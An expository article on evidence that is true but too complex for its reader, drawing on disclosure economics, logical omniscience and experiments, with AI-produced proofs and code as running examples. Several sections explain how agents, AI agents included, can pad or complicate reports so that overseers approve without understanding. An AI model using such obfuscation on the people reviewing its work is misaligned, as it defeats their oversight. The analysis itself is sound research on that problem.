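# Evidence that is genuine but too complex for its human reader to interpret

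## What does it mean for evidence to be genuine but beyond its reader?

Evidence is genuine but beyond its reader when it is authentic and true, yet too complex for the reader to work out what it implies for the decision at hand. People who make decisions often depend on someone who knows more than they do. Economists call the decision-maker the principal and the better-informed party the agent, and much of the economics of information is about what an agent will reveal and when a principal should believe it. The usual worry is that the agent will lie or withhold inconvenient facts. But even if the agent discloses everything truthfully, the principal may not be able to interpret it. AI agents make this problem worse because they can write far more than anyone can read.

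The first example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it with Anthropic's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. He published it only in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every inference, and it runs to about 17 million lines. McBurnett (2026) points out in *After the heroes* that no human has read it through. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, every day, would take about sixteen years.

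Suppose a bank asks an AI agent to rebuild its payments software and receives two million lines of code that do what the bank wanted. The bank's engineers can open any file, but they cannot review all of them before the launch, and a fault might lie in how two distant files interact.

Even a short technical analysis can be too difficult for its reader to judge. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a firm's officers showing an investor an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast reviewed by investment bankers, and a demonstration of new technology. The investor could read the papers in an afternoon but may lack the training to judge them.

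### Authenticity, correctness and interpretation

Three questions about evidence are easily confused. The first is whether it is authentic, meaning that it comes from the source it names, complete and unaltered. The second is whether it is correct, meaning that its statements are true and its inferences valid. The third is what it implies for the decision. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, accounts can be accurate even if the signature on them is forged, and a bank may really have reviewed a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

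The Riemann proof shows how much can be established by checking only authenticity and correctness. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same raw proof, so everyone was examining the same object. Several independent checking programs accepted that proof as valid. Two comparison tools also confirmed that its final theorem exactly matches the expert-vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. This last check already involves interpretation, because it concerns what the 17 million lines prove.

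Even when a computer has checked a proof, people may still have to work out whether it proves the theorem announced. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI submitted a machine-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. The committee that reviewed it reported that validity was the easy question and that the hard one was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced" (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test was a little too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission then passed. A principal who had asked only whether the proof was valid would have received a true answer and concluded more than it supported.

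How much of the evidence a principal needs to interpret depends on the decision. Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), in *Modes of Communication*, distinguish a journal editor, who only has to decide whether to accept a theorem, from colleagues who want to generalize it and probably have to understand the proof. Certification is enough for a number theorist who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis as a step in other work, but it is of almost no use to one who wants to know why the hypothesis holds. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a human-readable guide written with the help of AI models. Two days after the release, the guide was 265 pages long and still rested on thirteen numbered hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

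The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that something nobody can understand is not a proof, because a proof has to be intelligible and give insight. They seem right about what mathematicians want from proofs, but their argument does not bear on whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. A principal whose decision depends only on whether it is true can ignore the dispute over the word "proof".

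### The disclosure model

Economists have a standard way to describe evidence that an agent can withhold but not fake. The state is a full description of whatever the principal does not know. Each message *m* is available to the agent only in some set of states, *T*(*m*), so a principal who sees *m* learns that the true state is in *T*(*m*). In the modern statement by Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, a message is any set of states that contains the true one, so the agent can be vague but cannot say anything false.

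The best-known result in this model is unravelling, in which sceptical principals force agents to disclose everything. Suppose a seller's product has a quality from 1 to 10, each equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can prove it at no cost, and a buyer pays a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller stays silent, each gets the average, 5.5. Sellers of quality 6 and above then do better by proving their quality. Once they do, the average quality of the remaining silent sellers is lower, so the price they get falls.

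| Qualities still silent | Price for silence | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4, 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

A buyer should also assume the worst case that a vague statement allows. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box of apples. A buyer who reads "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven.

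Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a proof that does not go round by round. Any seller can reveal the exact quality, so in equilibrium no seller accepts a price below it. A buyer with correct expectations pays, on average, the average quality. Since none of the ten prices is below the matching quality and the two averages are equal, each price must equal its quality, which is what the seller would get under full disclosure.

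Titova and Zhang note that the result can fail when the principal, here the buyer, has only a few possible actions. If the price is fixed at 5, for example, the buyer can only take the product or leave it. When the seller says nothing, the buyer expects an average quality of 5.5 and buys, so even a seller whose product has quality 10 has no reason to say more.

In a second standard model, the principal can pay to learn the state directly. At the same fixed price of 5, buying blind gains the buyer 0.5 on average. A buyer who inspects first can refuse anything worth less than 5, which raises the average gain to 1.5, so inspection is worth any fee below 1. The classic treatment is Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), in which only the firm knows the return on its project unless an audit reveals it to the investor "without error". The firm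 formally bears the cost of the audit, though Townsend remarks that the contract can pass it on to the investor. The best contract without random audits looks like ordinary debt: the firm pays a fixed sum when returns are good, and pays less and is audited when they are bad. Once someone has paid for the audit, the investor knows the state.

### Where the models take understanding for granted

In each of these models the principal knows the map *T* and can compute with it without effort. That assumption is harmless when the evidence is a label with a number on it. But suppose the evidence is a genuine laboratory report that only a product of quality 7 could have produced. A chemist can read the quality from the report, but to a buyer who is not a chemist, it looks much the same as the report on a product of quality 3. If all ten sellers hand over full and truthful reports, this buyer pays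 each of them 5.5, the same price as in the top row of the table, where every seller stays silent. The seller of quality 10 has no better document to produce, and scepticism about silence doesn't help the buyer because no seller has withheld anything.

Milgrom and Grossman, founders of the theory, knew they were setting aside evidence that its reader can't interpret. Milgrom lists geological reports and satellite photographs among his possible signals and remarks that, without extra assumptions, a signal's form is "theoretically irrelevant to its ability to convey information". Grossman limits his result to disclosures that are easy to communicate. As an example of what this excludes, he gives a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical school to appreciate. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody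 can easily verify that.

Dewatripont and Tirole relax the assumption by treating understanding as something that takes effort. They start from the distinction between hard information, which the agent can substantiate to the principal, and soft information, which the principal has to take on trust. Economists had mostly treated these as two types, but Dewatripont and Tirole make hardness a matter of degree that depends on both parties. A thirty-page proof is soft to a reader who has one minute or little mathematics, and such a reader will judge the author instead. It moves closer to hard information as the reader's skill, time and motivation grow and as the author takes more trouble over the writing. In their model the agent puts in effort *x* and the principal effort *y*, each between 0 and 1, and the principal grasps the content with probability *p* = *xy*. Otherwise the information stays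 soft. If both efforts are one half, the principal understands one time in four, and if the agent makes no effort, no amount of study helps. Alpöge seems to have made little effort to be understood. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge made his proof long partly as a joke and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Other agents may have more strategic reasons to be obscure.

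Another way is to let the principal read with error. Suppose the buyer facing a price of 5 gets a complete and accurate inspection report for free, but correctly reads it as "good" (6 or above) or "not good" only 80 percent of the time. The report is then worth 0.5 to this buyer, half of what it is worth to a perfect reader. At 60 percent it is worth nothing. The buyer is still right more often than wrong, but a reading of "not good" is too unreliable to justify walking away from a purchase that looks favourable on average, so the buyer buys whatever the report seems to say. Having a second auditor vouch for the report would not raise its value, because the report has no flaw. Townsend's model does not cover this case, although he mentions imperfect verification as a possible extension.

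There may also be an absolute limit on how much the principal can take in. Milgrom sketches a version in which the seller has *N* observations about the product and the buyer can assimilate only *k* of them. The seller reports the *k* most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A buyer who can take in only three of ten test results, and sees scores of 9, 8 and 8, concludes that the other seven are 8 or lower. Scepticism puts a ceiling on those seven scores but doesn't reveal what they are. This buyer still understands the three reported results perfectly, whereas a person who opens three of the 175,187 files that Rubinstein counts in the Riemann release may not understand even those three.

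### Logical omniscience

Proofs raise a further problem, which would remain even if they were easy to read. A theorem is true in every state, so a valid proof of it is available in every state. *T*(*m*) is therefore the set of all states, and a principal who sees the proof can't rule any of them out. In the standard model, this principal already gave the theorem probability 1 before seeing the proof.

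*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) derives this conclusion from the rule of probability theory that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since that is a mathematical truth, every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfect Bayesian, whose beliefs obey the laws of probability exactly, must then be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience. The paper uses the Riemann hypothesis as one of its examples of a statement about which mathematicians were reasonably unsure at the time. Under the standard model, their doubt was a mistake even then, and the 2026 proof should not have changed anyone's beliefs about the hypothesis.

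The same paper distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will output. Someone may not know the input and have to look, or may know both the program and the input but not have worked out the result, which can be done by thinking alone. The bank's uncertainty about its new software is largely of this second, logical kind, because the engineers have the complete code, and the code determines whether the software ever pays the same invoice twice on a given sequence of inputs. The investor's uncertainty is a mixture, because the sales figures in a forecast are facts about the world, but their implications under the forecast's assumptions have to be calculated.

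No repair is generally accepted. *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022) describes a partial one by the philosopher Daniel Garber. It keeps certainty for statements that are true by their simple and-or-not form, but treats "*A* entails *B*" as an opaque sentence about which a reasoner may be unsure. Kenny Easwaran objected that a mathematician may reasonably doubt a theorem even after writing a proof whose every step she understands, and that Garber's scheme seems unable to allow this. His objection applies especially well to long proofs, because small doubts add up over many steps. An algorithm by Garrabrant and colleagues treats probabilities as market prices for mathematical statements and revises them as proofs come in, so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at bounded risk. It shows that sensible degrees of belief can come before proof, but its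 designers call it impractical. Faster computers would not make the ideal achievable either. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sound theory, so an AI principal would also fall short.

### Information as the output of a long computation

A proof spares its reader work that the reader could not have done. Silvio Micali co-invented interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. In MIT News' *Algorithmic incentives*, he says that computer scientists prize the result of a long computation, "a computation I cannot do myself", while economists treat knowledge as a probability distribution that gives an accurate picture of the world.

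The article gives the example of a party with 20 possible guests and a list of conditions about who will come with whom. The host can see all the conditions, and they determine exactly how many of the 1,048,576 possible guest lists are acceptable. An economist's ideal principal would already know that number, but a host with a pencil has no idea what it is. The host can check in a minute whether a single list named by an agent works. But if the agent truthfully says that exactly 300 lists work, the host has no comparably quick way to confirm it, even though the information is useful.

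Some recent work tries to account for this kind of limit when measuring information. In Claude Shannon's classical theory, processing data by a fixed rule cannot add information to it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues argue that such processing can add information for an observer with limited computing power. The game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman play from little more than the rules of its games and a learning procedure, yet on the classical account it had learned next to nothing. Conversely, a good pseudorandom generator produces its output by a short, simple process, but no efficient procedure can tell that output from noise without the secret starting value. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), which discusses how to check AI results in physics, draws on the same work to separate what data contain in theory from what an observer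 with limited computing power can extract.

Finzi and colleagues call their measure of learnable structure epiplexity. It depends on the observer, as any measure of complexity for a principal must. But it includes all the structure an observer can learn, whether or not it is relevant to a particular task. Two reports could have the same epiplexity for an investor even if only one bears on whether to buy the shares.

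## When does an informed party explain, and when does it complicate?

An informed party explains when it needs the principal's understanding to win approval. When the principal would probably approve anyway, explaining can only put the approval at risk, so the informed party may say as little as it can or make its evidence harder to follow. Economists have derived this in models where everyone is rational and nobody lies. The models have different implications for what a principal should conclude from a document that is hard to read, mainly because their assumptions differ on whether an honest informed party could have written a simpler one.

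### Explanation takes two

In the model of Dewatripont and Tirole, an agent proposes something to a principal, who can approve or refuse. Approval is worth *s* to the agent whether the proposal is good or bad. The principal gains from approving a good proposal, loses from approving a bad one, and gets nothing by refusing. Trust, written *a* here, is the probability that the proposal is good for the principal. The principal understands the explanation and learns whether the proposal is good with probability *p* = *xy*, where *x* is the agent's effort and *y* is the principal's. In the basic version, the agent does not know whether the proposal is good. For example, a software vendor may know its product thoroughly but not know whether it suits a particular bank.

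Dewatripont and Tirole call a decision supervisory if understanding only helps the principal choose. The journal editor's decision on a thirty-page proof is supervisory, because an editor who trusted the author completely could accept the proof unread. So is a retail investor's decision to follow an analyst's tip. A decision is executive if the principal cannot act without understanding, as when an engineer has to maintain a program.

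This example illustrates the model with invented numbers. An effort of *e* reduces either side's payoff by *c*(−ln(1 − *e*) − *e*), which is zero when *e* is zero and grows without limit as *e* approaches 1. Approval is worth 1 to the agent. Approving a good proposal gains the principal 1, and approving a bad one loses 3. A principal who understands nothing therefore expects *a* − 3(1 − *a*) from approving, which is positive only if trust, *a*, exceeds 0.75.

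Below that threshold, the principal approves only after learning that the proposal is good. A little more effort by the agent brings an expected gain of *ay* per unit and costs *cx*/(1 − *x*) per unit, so the agent tries harder until the two are equal. The principal faces the same calculation with *x* and *y* exchanged. Both efforts then equal 1 − *c*/*a*, as long as *c* is smaller than *a*. With trust *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2, each side makes an effort of 0.6 and the principal understands 36 percent of the time. Doubling *c* to 0.4 cuts this to 4 percent, because each side also tries less when the other does. At *c* = 0.5 communication stops. Another equilibrium always exists, in which neither side tries because neither expects the other to, but Dewatripont and Tirole assume that the parties avoid it.

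The principal's stake matters in the same way. Dewatripont and Tirole treat shared responsibility for a decision as a smaller stake, because each reviewer has less to gain from getting it right. In the illustration with *c* = 0.2, halving the principal's gains and losses reduces understanding from 36 to 18 percent, partly because the agent explains less to a less attentive reader. Raising the stakes does not cancel the effect of complexity. *A robust measure of complexity* (2025) defines one task as more complex than another if people are less likely to solve it correctly whatever the reward. For any task on which people choose their effort optimally, there is a more complex one on which they put in less effort at every level of reward.

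However, agents can also reveal more when attention takes the principal more effort. In *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024), the agent decides how much to reveal, not how clearly to write, and can reveal more because the principal might otherwise not listen at all. This result holds when the agent knows either how much effort attention takes the principal or how good the principal's alternative is, but it still depends on the agent needing to be heard.

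### Why more trust can mean less explanation

Once trust passes the threshold, a supervisory principal will approve without reading. Explaining could then only lose the agent that approval, so it stops, and the principal has nothing useful to study. With *c* = 0.2 and trust of 0.74, the principal's payoff, net of effort, is about 0.28. It drops to zero at the threshold, rises to 0.20 when trust is 0.8, and regains its earlier level only at about 0.82. The agent's payoff jumps from 0.28 to 1 at the threshold.

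The principal in this example would still like to read the explanation. If the agent had kept its effort at 0.75 when trust was 0.8, the principal would have studied the explanation and earned about 0.41 instead of 0.20. Being able to approve without reading hurts the principal here. A principal who could not act without understanding would earn 0.32, because the agent would have to explain.

The principal can do better if the agent knows whether the proposal is good. Below the threshold, agents with bad proposals have no reason to explain them, and agents with good ones try harder because they know the effort is worthwhile. With *c* = 0.2 and trust of 0.5, the principal then understands a good proposal about half the time. Above the threshold, the principal may still approve proposals unread. But if the principal expects good proposals to come with real explanations, and treats a failure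 to understand as a bad sign, agents with good proposals have to explain them. At trust of 0.8, this raises the principal's payoff from 0.20 to about 0.35. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the principal may benefit from a reputation for refusing proposals it cannot follow. This stops working at very high levels of trust, where the principal would rather approve a proposal unread than study it.

Principals can also use cues, which are information about the agent's credibility rather than the proposal. A track record or an endorsement is usually quicker to assess than the evidence itself. A favorable cue encourages the principal to read the proposal, unless it is strong enough to justify approval on its own. In the basic version with *c* = 0.2, a principal whose cue supports trust of only 0.3 understands the proposal 11 percent of the time. At 0.7, both sides find more effort worthwhile and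 the figure rises to 51 percent. At 0.8, the principal approves the proposal without reading it.

### When a good agent gains from complexity

Dewatripont and Tirole's basic model explains why agents stop explaining, but not why they would make an effort to complicate things. Perez-Richet and Prady (2012) address this in *Complicating to Persuade?* with a model of certification. They had in mind complaints that certifiers, such as rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, examined very complex products too little and approved too many of them.

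In their model, the agent knows whether its product is good and chooses how complex to make the report on it. Each product has a natural level of complexity, and an agent with a good product loses something by departing from the level that suits it. The principal sees how complex the report is and decides how well to understand it, which takes more effort when the report is complex. The principal then gets an imperfect signal of quality and approves the product if the signal is high enough.

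Good and bad agents end up choosing the same complexity. If good products came with 20-page reports and bad ones with 40-page reports, the principal could decide by counting pages, so sellers of bad products would switch to 20 pages. Perez-Richet and Prady assume that such imitation is worthwhile. Many shared levels of complexity are then possible. Perez-Richet and Prady select the one that good agents prefer, reasoning that bad agents have to copy whatever good agents choose.

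Simple reports help the principal recognise good agents, but even good agents may prefer complex ones, because complexity also changes how strong a signal the principal demands. A principal who leans towards approval, meaning one who would approve without any evidence, becomes more lenient as the evidence gets harder to read, while one who leans towards refusal becomes stricter.

In a numerical version of Perez-Richet and Prady's example with normally distributed signals, let the signal have a standard deviation of 1 and an average of *d* for good products and −*d* for bad ones, so that *d* measures understanding. Suppose that approving blindly has half the expected loss of refusing blindly for a principal leaning towards approval, and twice the expected loss for one leaning towards refusal.

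| Principal leans towards | Understanding *d* | Good products approved | Bad products approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.5 | 88% | 58% |
| Approval | 0.25 | 95% | 87% |
| Refusal | 0.5 | 42% | 12% |
| Refusal | 0.25 | 13% | 5% |

Halving the principal's understanding helps good agents a little and bad agents a lot if the principal leans towards approval, but it hurts both if the principal leans towards refusal. Complexity inflation, where all agents make their reports more complex than is natural for a good product, can therefore arise only when the principal leans towards approval.

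Even then, complexity inflation may not arise. If understanding starts at *d* = 2, a good product passes 98.5 percent of the time, and halving understanding would lower that to 91 percent. In this example, good agents benefit from a further loss of understanding only when *d* is below about 0.59. Complexity inflation is therefore most likely where the principal is optimistic and could not have understood much anyway. It always leaves the principal worse off, even though the principal behaves rationally throughout.

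The result that good and bad agents choose the same complexity assumes the principal can see how complex a report is. If the principal cannot judge this, the two types can choose differently. In that case, bad agents always complicate when the principal leans towards approval.

### Better products can also be more complex

*The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) models an agent who chooses both the quality and the complexity of a product. The agent earns more when the principal accepts a bad product than a good one, for instance because good products cost more to produce. Complexity makes the principal more likely to misjudge the product's quality. It attracts agents because principals can misjudge even a simple product. If simple products were perfectly readable, agents would make only good, simple ones, and principals would accept them all.

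Suppose the principal misreads 5% of simple products and 25% of complex ones, and accepts a product if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The table gives the chance of acceptance, assuming the principal infers nothing from complexity itself.

| Trust | Good and simple | Good and complex | Bad and simple | Bad and complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 75% | 5% | 25% |
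| 0.9 | 95% | 100% | 5% | 100% |

At trust of 0.9, a complex product that gets an unfavourable reading still has a 75 percent chance of being good, so the principal accepts it. An unfavourable reading of a simple product would be reliable enough to make the principal refuse, so an agent with a good product complicates it to avoid being misread. At trust of 0.2, the principal rejects anything complex, so even an agent with a bad product keeps it simple and hopes the principal misreads it as good. Intermediate trust is the only case in which agents with good products simplify while agents with bad ones complicate. Asriyan and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model, with a range where agents mix between the two choices.

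Complexity is thus a bad sign only when the principal's trust in the agent is moderate. When trust is very low or very high, good and bad agents make their products equally complex, so the principal learns nothing from the complexity.

In Asriyan and colleagues' model, when an agent's interests move close enough to the principal's, the agent makes good products more often. The principal becomes more trusting, and products become both better and more complex. Stronger demand for a product instead makes principals less choosy, and products become more complex and worse. Dewatripont and Tirole also found that closer alignment can reduce explanation, but in their model the agent had no control over quality, so the principal could lose overall.

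Adding a few honest agents to the market doesn't change average quality or complexity, because the others respond by making bad products more often. Both start to rise only when there are too many honest agents for the others to offset. Asriyan and colleagues point to US laws that require some financial brokers to act in their clients' interests. Other researchers had found that brokers under such a duty offered better products. The model predicts that these products should also be more complex, which nobody had tested when the paper appeared.

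### Disclosure rules and limited attention

If agents do not explain voluntarily, a regulator might force them to disclose. The unravelling argument suggests that this is unnecessary because customers already take silence as a bad sign, but it assumes that customers understand what sellers disclose. Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, drop that assumption and find that sellers may stay silent if too few customers can understand a disclosure. A mandate then benefits the customers who understand, makes no difference to those who do not, and harms the seller. Fishman and Hagerty therefore expect mandatory disclosure in markets where product information is hard to understand.

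A seller may also respond to a mandate by burying the required information. Dewatripont and Tirole had already noted that managers sometimes flood a board of directors with minor information, and that patent attorneys cite many loosely related patents so that a busy examiner will miss the closest ones. Supplying too much information may look thorough, so it arouses less suspicion than supplying very little.

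Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, models this. The principal can study only a few topics, two in the simplest case, and does not know in advance which ones matter. If the principal will refuse by default, the agent points to the most favourable topics and explains them well. If the principal will approve by default, the agent would rather not mention anything relevant. When the law requires the agent to disclose a relevant item, the agent adds many irrelevant ones. A principal who picks two items at random from a list of 100 has a 2 percent chance of finding the one that matters, and may decide that looking is not worth the effort. Persson cites a review of checking accounts at the ten largest US banks, which found that the median disclosure statement was 111 pages long.

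Requiring plain language does not fully solve the problem, because the agent can complicate the product itself. A landlord could split a single monthly rent into separate charges for maintenance, utilities, parking, laundry and moving in. Each charge may be clear, but a tenant who can study only two of them learns little about the total. Persson concludes that regulators may have to restrict product design as well as the wording of disclosures. *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention* reaches a similarly pessimistic result for a different reason. Its observers divide their attention among disclosed signals and must also consider what silence implies, and requiring more disclosure can make their beliefs less accurate.

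Persson's result is strongest when irrelevant items take almost no effort to produce. An AI agent easily meets that condition, since it can write a hundred pages of padding in minutes. But it can also write a clear explanation with little effort, so which one the principal gets still depends on whether the agent needs the principal to understand.

Competition between agents helps in some of these models and hurts in others. In Asriyan and colleagues' model, a principal who can easily find another agent becomes harder to please, and products become better and simpler. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) has two agents and a principal who must make an effort to process information. If the effort is great enough, the principal learns from only one agent, and an agent who held something back could lose the principal to the other. There is then an equilibrium in which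 the principal does as well as possible. In Persson's model, anyone can enter. As proposals become easier to send, the number of poor ones grows until the principal stops screening and picks some at random. A principal might therefore do better to ask two known agents than to invite submissions from everyone.

### What can a principal infer from complexity?

An agent may make a report complex to discourage the principal from reading it closely, or because the news is complicated and a simple account would leave out something important. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) models both motives in company reports. A manager has to report some news and can choose a simple report that loses some information, a complex one that fully informs expert investors, or a padded one that informs hardly anyone. All investors can see whether a report is complex, but non-experts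 cannot tell informative complexity from padding.

Managers want the share price to react strongly to good news and weakly to bad news. If enough investors are experts, managers with very good news write complex, informative reports, those with very bad news pad theirs, and those in between write simple ones. Aghamolla and Smith found the same pattern in companies' quarterly reports from 1994 to 2019. Firms whose share prices rose or fell the most around the announcement tended to write the most complex reports. But the differences are small. The average Fog index, a readability formula based on sentence length and long words, stays close to 19.6 whatever the share-price reaction. That reaction is also only a stand-in for what the manager knew.

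An investor who sees only that a report is complex can infer that the news is probably big, but not whether it is good. The model has one equilibrium in which complex reports are good news on average. It has a second, in which they are bad news on average, when simple reports inform the average investor almost as well as complex ones. If most investors are not experts, managers with good news write simply, and complexity again tends to be a bad sign. The possibility of padding also harms honest managers. Some with fairly good news avoid informative complexity because investors might mistake it for padding, and investors end up knowing less than if nobody could pad.

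Bertomeu (2023) argues in *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity* that the equilibrium that always exists conflicts with the evidence, because it implies that markets welcome complexity. He proposes a simpler model in which firms' values are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. A simple report reveals only whether a firm is above average. A complex report gives the exact value, but investors understand it only some of the time. If they understand it three times in four, firms worth less than 0.5 pad their reports, firms between 0.5 and 0.67 write simple ones, and firms above 0.67 write complex ones that are meant to inform.

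Investors in this example value a firm with a simple report at 0.58 and a firm whose report they cannot follow at 0.33. The lower valuation is correct on average, but one in seven of the reports that investors cannot follow comes from the best third of firms, which are worth 0.83 on average. These firms have no simple way to show how good they are. They accept the risk of a heavy discount because investors understand their reports most of the time.

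What a principal should infer from a complex explanation therefore depends on how often good proposals need one. Dewatripont and Tirole sketch a case that makes this easy to calculate. The principal has time to read only one document. Some good proposals can be explained in one document and others need two, but an agent with a bad proposal always sends two so that the principal cannot work out whether it is good. With the same gain of 1 and loss of 3 as before, the principal must be at least 75 percent sure that a proposal is good to approve it. The table gives the probability that a proposal is good when two documents arrive.

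| Good proposals that need two documents | Starting trust 0.8 | Starting trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 29% | 47% |
| Half | 67% | 82% |
| All | 80% | 90% |

Receiving two documents is strong evidence of a bad proposal if good agents could nearly always have been brief, but it is no evidence if every good proposal needs two. In the middle row, a principal with starting trust of 0.8 is right to refuse, but this turns away half of the good proposals. A principal with starting trust of 0.9 is right to approve, but then every bad proposal gets through. Having time to read both documents would solve the problem for either principal, because the agent would no longer gain by sending more than necessary.

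A principal who understands somewhat more can end up worse off. *When Competence Hurts* (Franaszek 2021) develops this case into a full model, in which the principal may fail to understand either because the matter is complex or because the agent has made it so, and cannot tell which. In one example, starting trust is 0.8, the gains and losses are the same as before, and the matter is equally likely to be simple or complex. A principal who understands complex messages 60 percent of the time refuses whatever remains unclear, so the agent has to explain good proposals properly, and the principal's payoff is 0.64. A principal who understands them 70 percent of the time catches more of the bad proposals that agents try to obscure, so what remains unclear is just likely enough to be good that the principal approves it. Agents with complex good proposals then stop explaining them, more bad proposals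 get through, and the payoff falls to 0.41. Franaszek assumes that the parties settle on the outcome the agent prefers, so this reversal is possible but not a general rule.

*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which agents sometimes used complexity to hide information. But distrusting everything complex would be a mistake where honest agents have no simpler option. A bank should not think worse of its new payments software because the code runs to two million lines, since no one-page program could do the job. It would have better reason for suspicion if it asked for a list of known faults and received 300 pages. Alpöge guessed that most of his Riemann proof was unnecessary, which would also be a reason for suspicion if someone had to read the proof to find out whether the theorem was true. But independent programs have checked every step, so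 the extra length is no evidence against the proof.

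## How well do people judge evidence that is true but hard to process?

People often misread evidence that is hard to process, and many overestimate how well they have read it. When they can't follow it, they tend to judge the source instead. Most economic models of complexity assume that principals know how often they make mistakes and allow for them. In experiments, principals don't allow for their mistakes enough, and agents learn to profit from this.

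### An experiment with long sums

Jin and colleagues studied this with an arithmetic game between an agent and a principal. In each round, a computer showed the agent a secret number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. The agent had to report it truthfully but could choose how long to make the report. A report of length 1 gave the number itself. For a longer report, the computer picked up to 20 whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number, so a 3 might appear as 7, −4, 9, −10 and 1. The principal then had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without paper or a calculator. Principals earned more for accurate guesses and agents earned more for high ones, and everyone knew this.

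If long reports are hard enough to read, the unravelling argument implies that agents will report every number above 1 as simply as possible, because principals should treat a long report, like silence, as bad news.

The 294 players, who switched at random between the two roles for 30 rounds, did not behave like this. Agents chose long reports (15 numbers or more) 38 percent of the time. They chose them mostly when the number was low, but even agents with a 5 chose them in 39 percent of rounds.

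| Secret number | Short reports (1–5 numbers) | Long reports (15–20 numbers) | Average guess, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 73% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 19% | 62% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 34% | 39% | 5.2 |
| 7 | 58% | 20% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 80% | 9% | 9.6 |

Principals lowered their guesses when they saw a long report, but not by enough. When reports contained the full 20 numbers, the secret number averaged 3.5 and the guess averaged 4.1. Part of that gap arose because the computer guessed at random for principals who ran out of time. Without those rounds, the average over-guess falls from 0.66 to 0.48. Agents gained from hiding low numbers. Those with a 2 could expect to earn 71 percent more, measured from the lowest possible payoff, than if principals had always known the number.

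Principals kept misjudging long reports despite feedback. After every round, both players learned the secret number, the length of the report and the guess, but principals' average error on long reports fell only from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. Agents were also learning. Over time, those whose secret number was 1 made their reports longer, and those with a 10 made theirs much shorter. In separate sessions without feedback, principals' average error on long reports was 1.16, almost the same as the 1.13 in the main sessions.

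Yet feedback does help when agents can only disclose a number or stay silent. In earlier experiments with that choice, repeated feedback brought people close to the unravelling prediction, probably because silence leaves the principal nothing to interpret and "assume the worst" is an easy rule to learn. With a long report, the principal works out a total and has to decide how far to trust it. Someone who gets the total wrong can blame a slip in that particular sum. Jin and colleagues suggest that overconfident people may learn unevenly from feedback about their own ability.

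### Naivety and overconfidence

A principal can misjudge a long report by failing to see why the agent made it complex (naivety) or by trusting their own reading of it too much (overconfidence). Either mistake can lead to exactly the same guess.

Suppose a principal adds up a long report and gets 7. In the experiment, only about 5 percent of long reports actually added up to 7, while more than half added up to 1, 2 or 3. If the principal adds correctly 72.5 percent of the time, which is Jin and colleagues' estimate for the players, and each of the nine wrong totals is equally likely, then a total of 7 is right only 56 percent of the time. The most profitable guess is 6. A naive principal, who thinks a long report is equally likely to add up to any of the ten numbers, guesses 7. An overconfident principal, who knows that long reports usually have low totals but believes their own sums are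 right 90 percent of the time, also guesses 7.

Jin and colleagues therefore measured the two errors separately. After the last round, they asked players for the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. They classed the 12.6 percent who answered too high as naive. Most players were more suspicious than they needed to be. The average answer was 2.5, while the true average was 3.6. But during the game, principals had guessed 4.2 on average for these reports. Most people seem to have known that long reports tended to mean low secret numbers, but not to have applied this to the report in front of them.

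To measure overconfidence, the experimenters asked 160 of the players to add up four more sets of 20 numbers, with no agent involved, and then to say how many they thought they had got right. Of these players, 33.8 percent overestimated their score, by an average of 1.5 answers.

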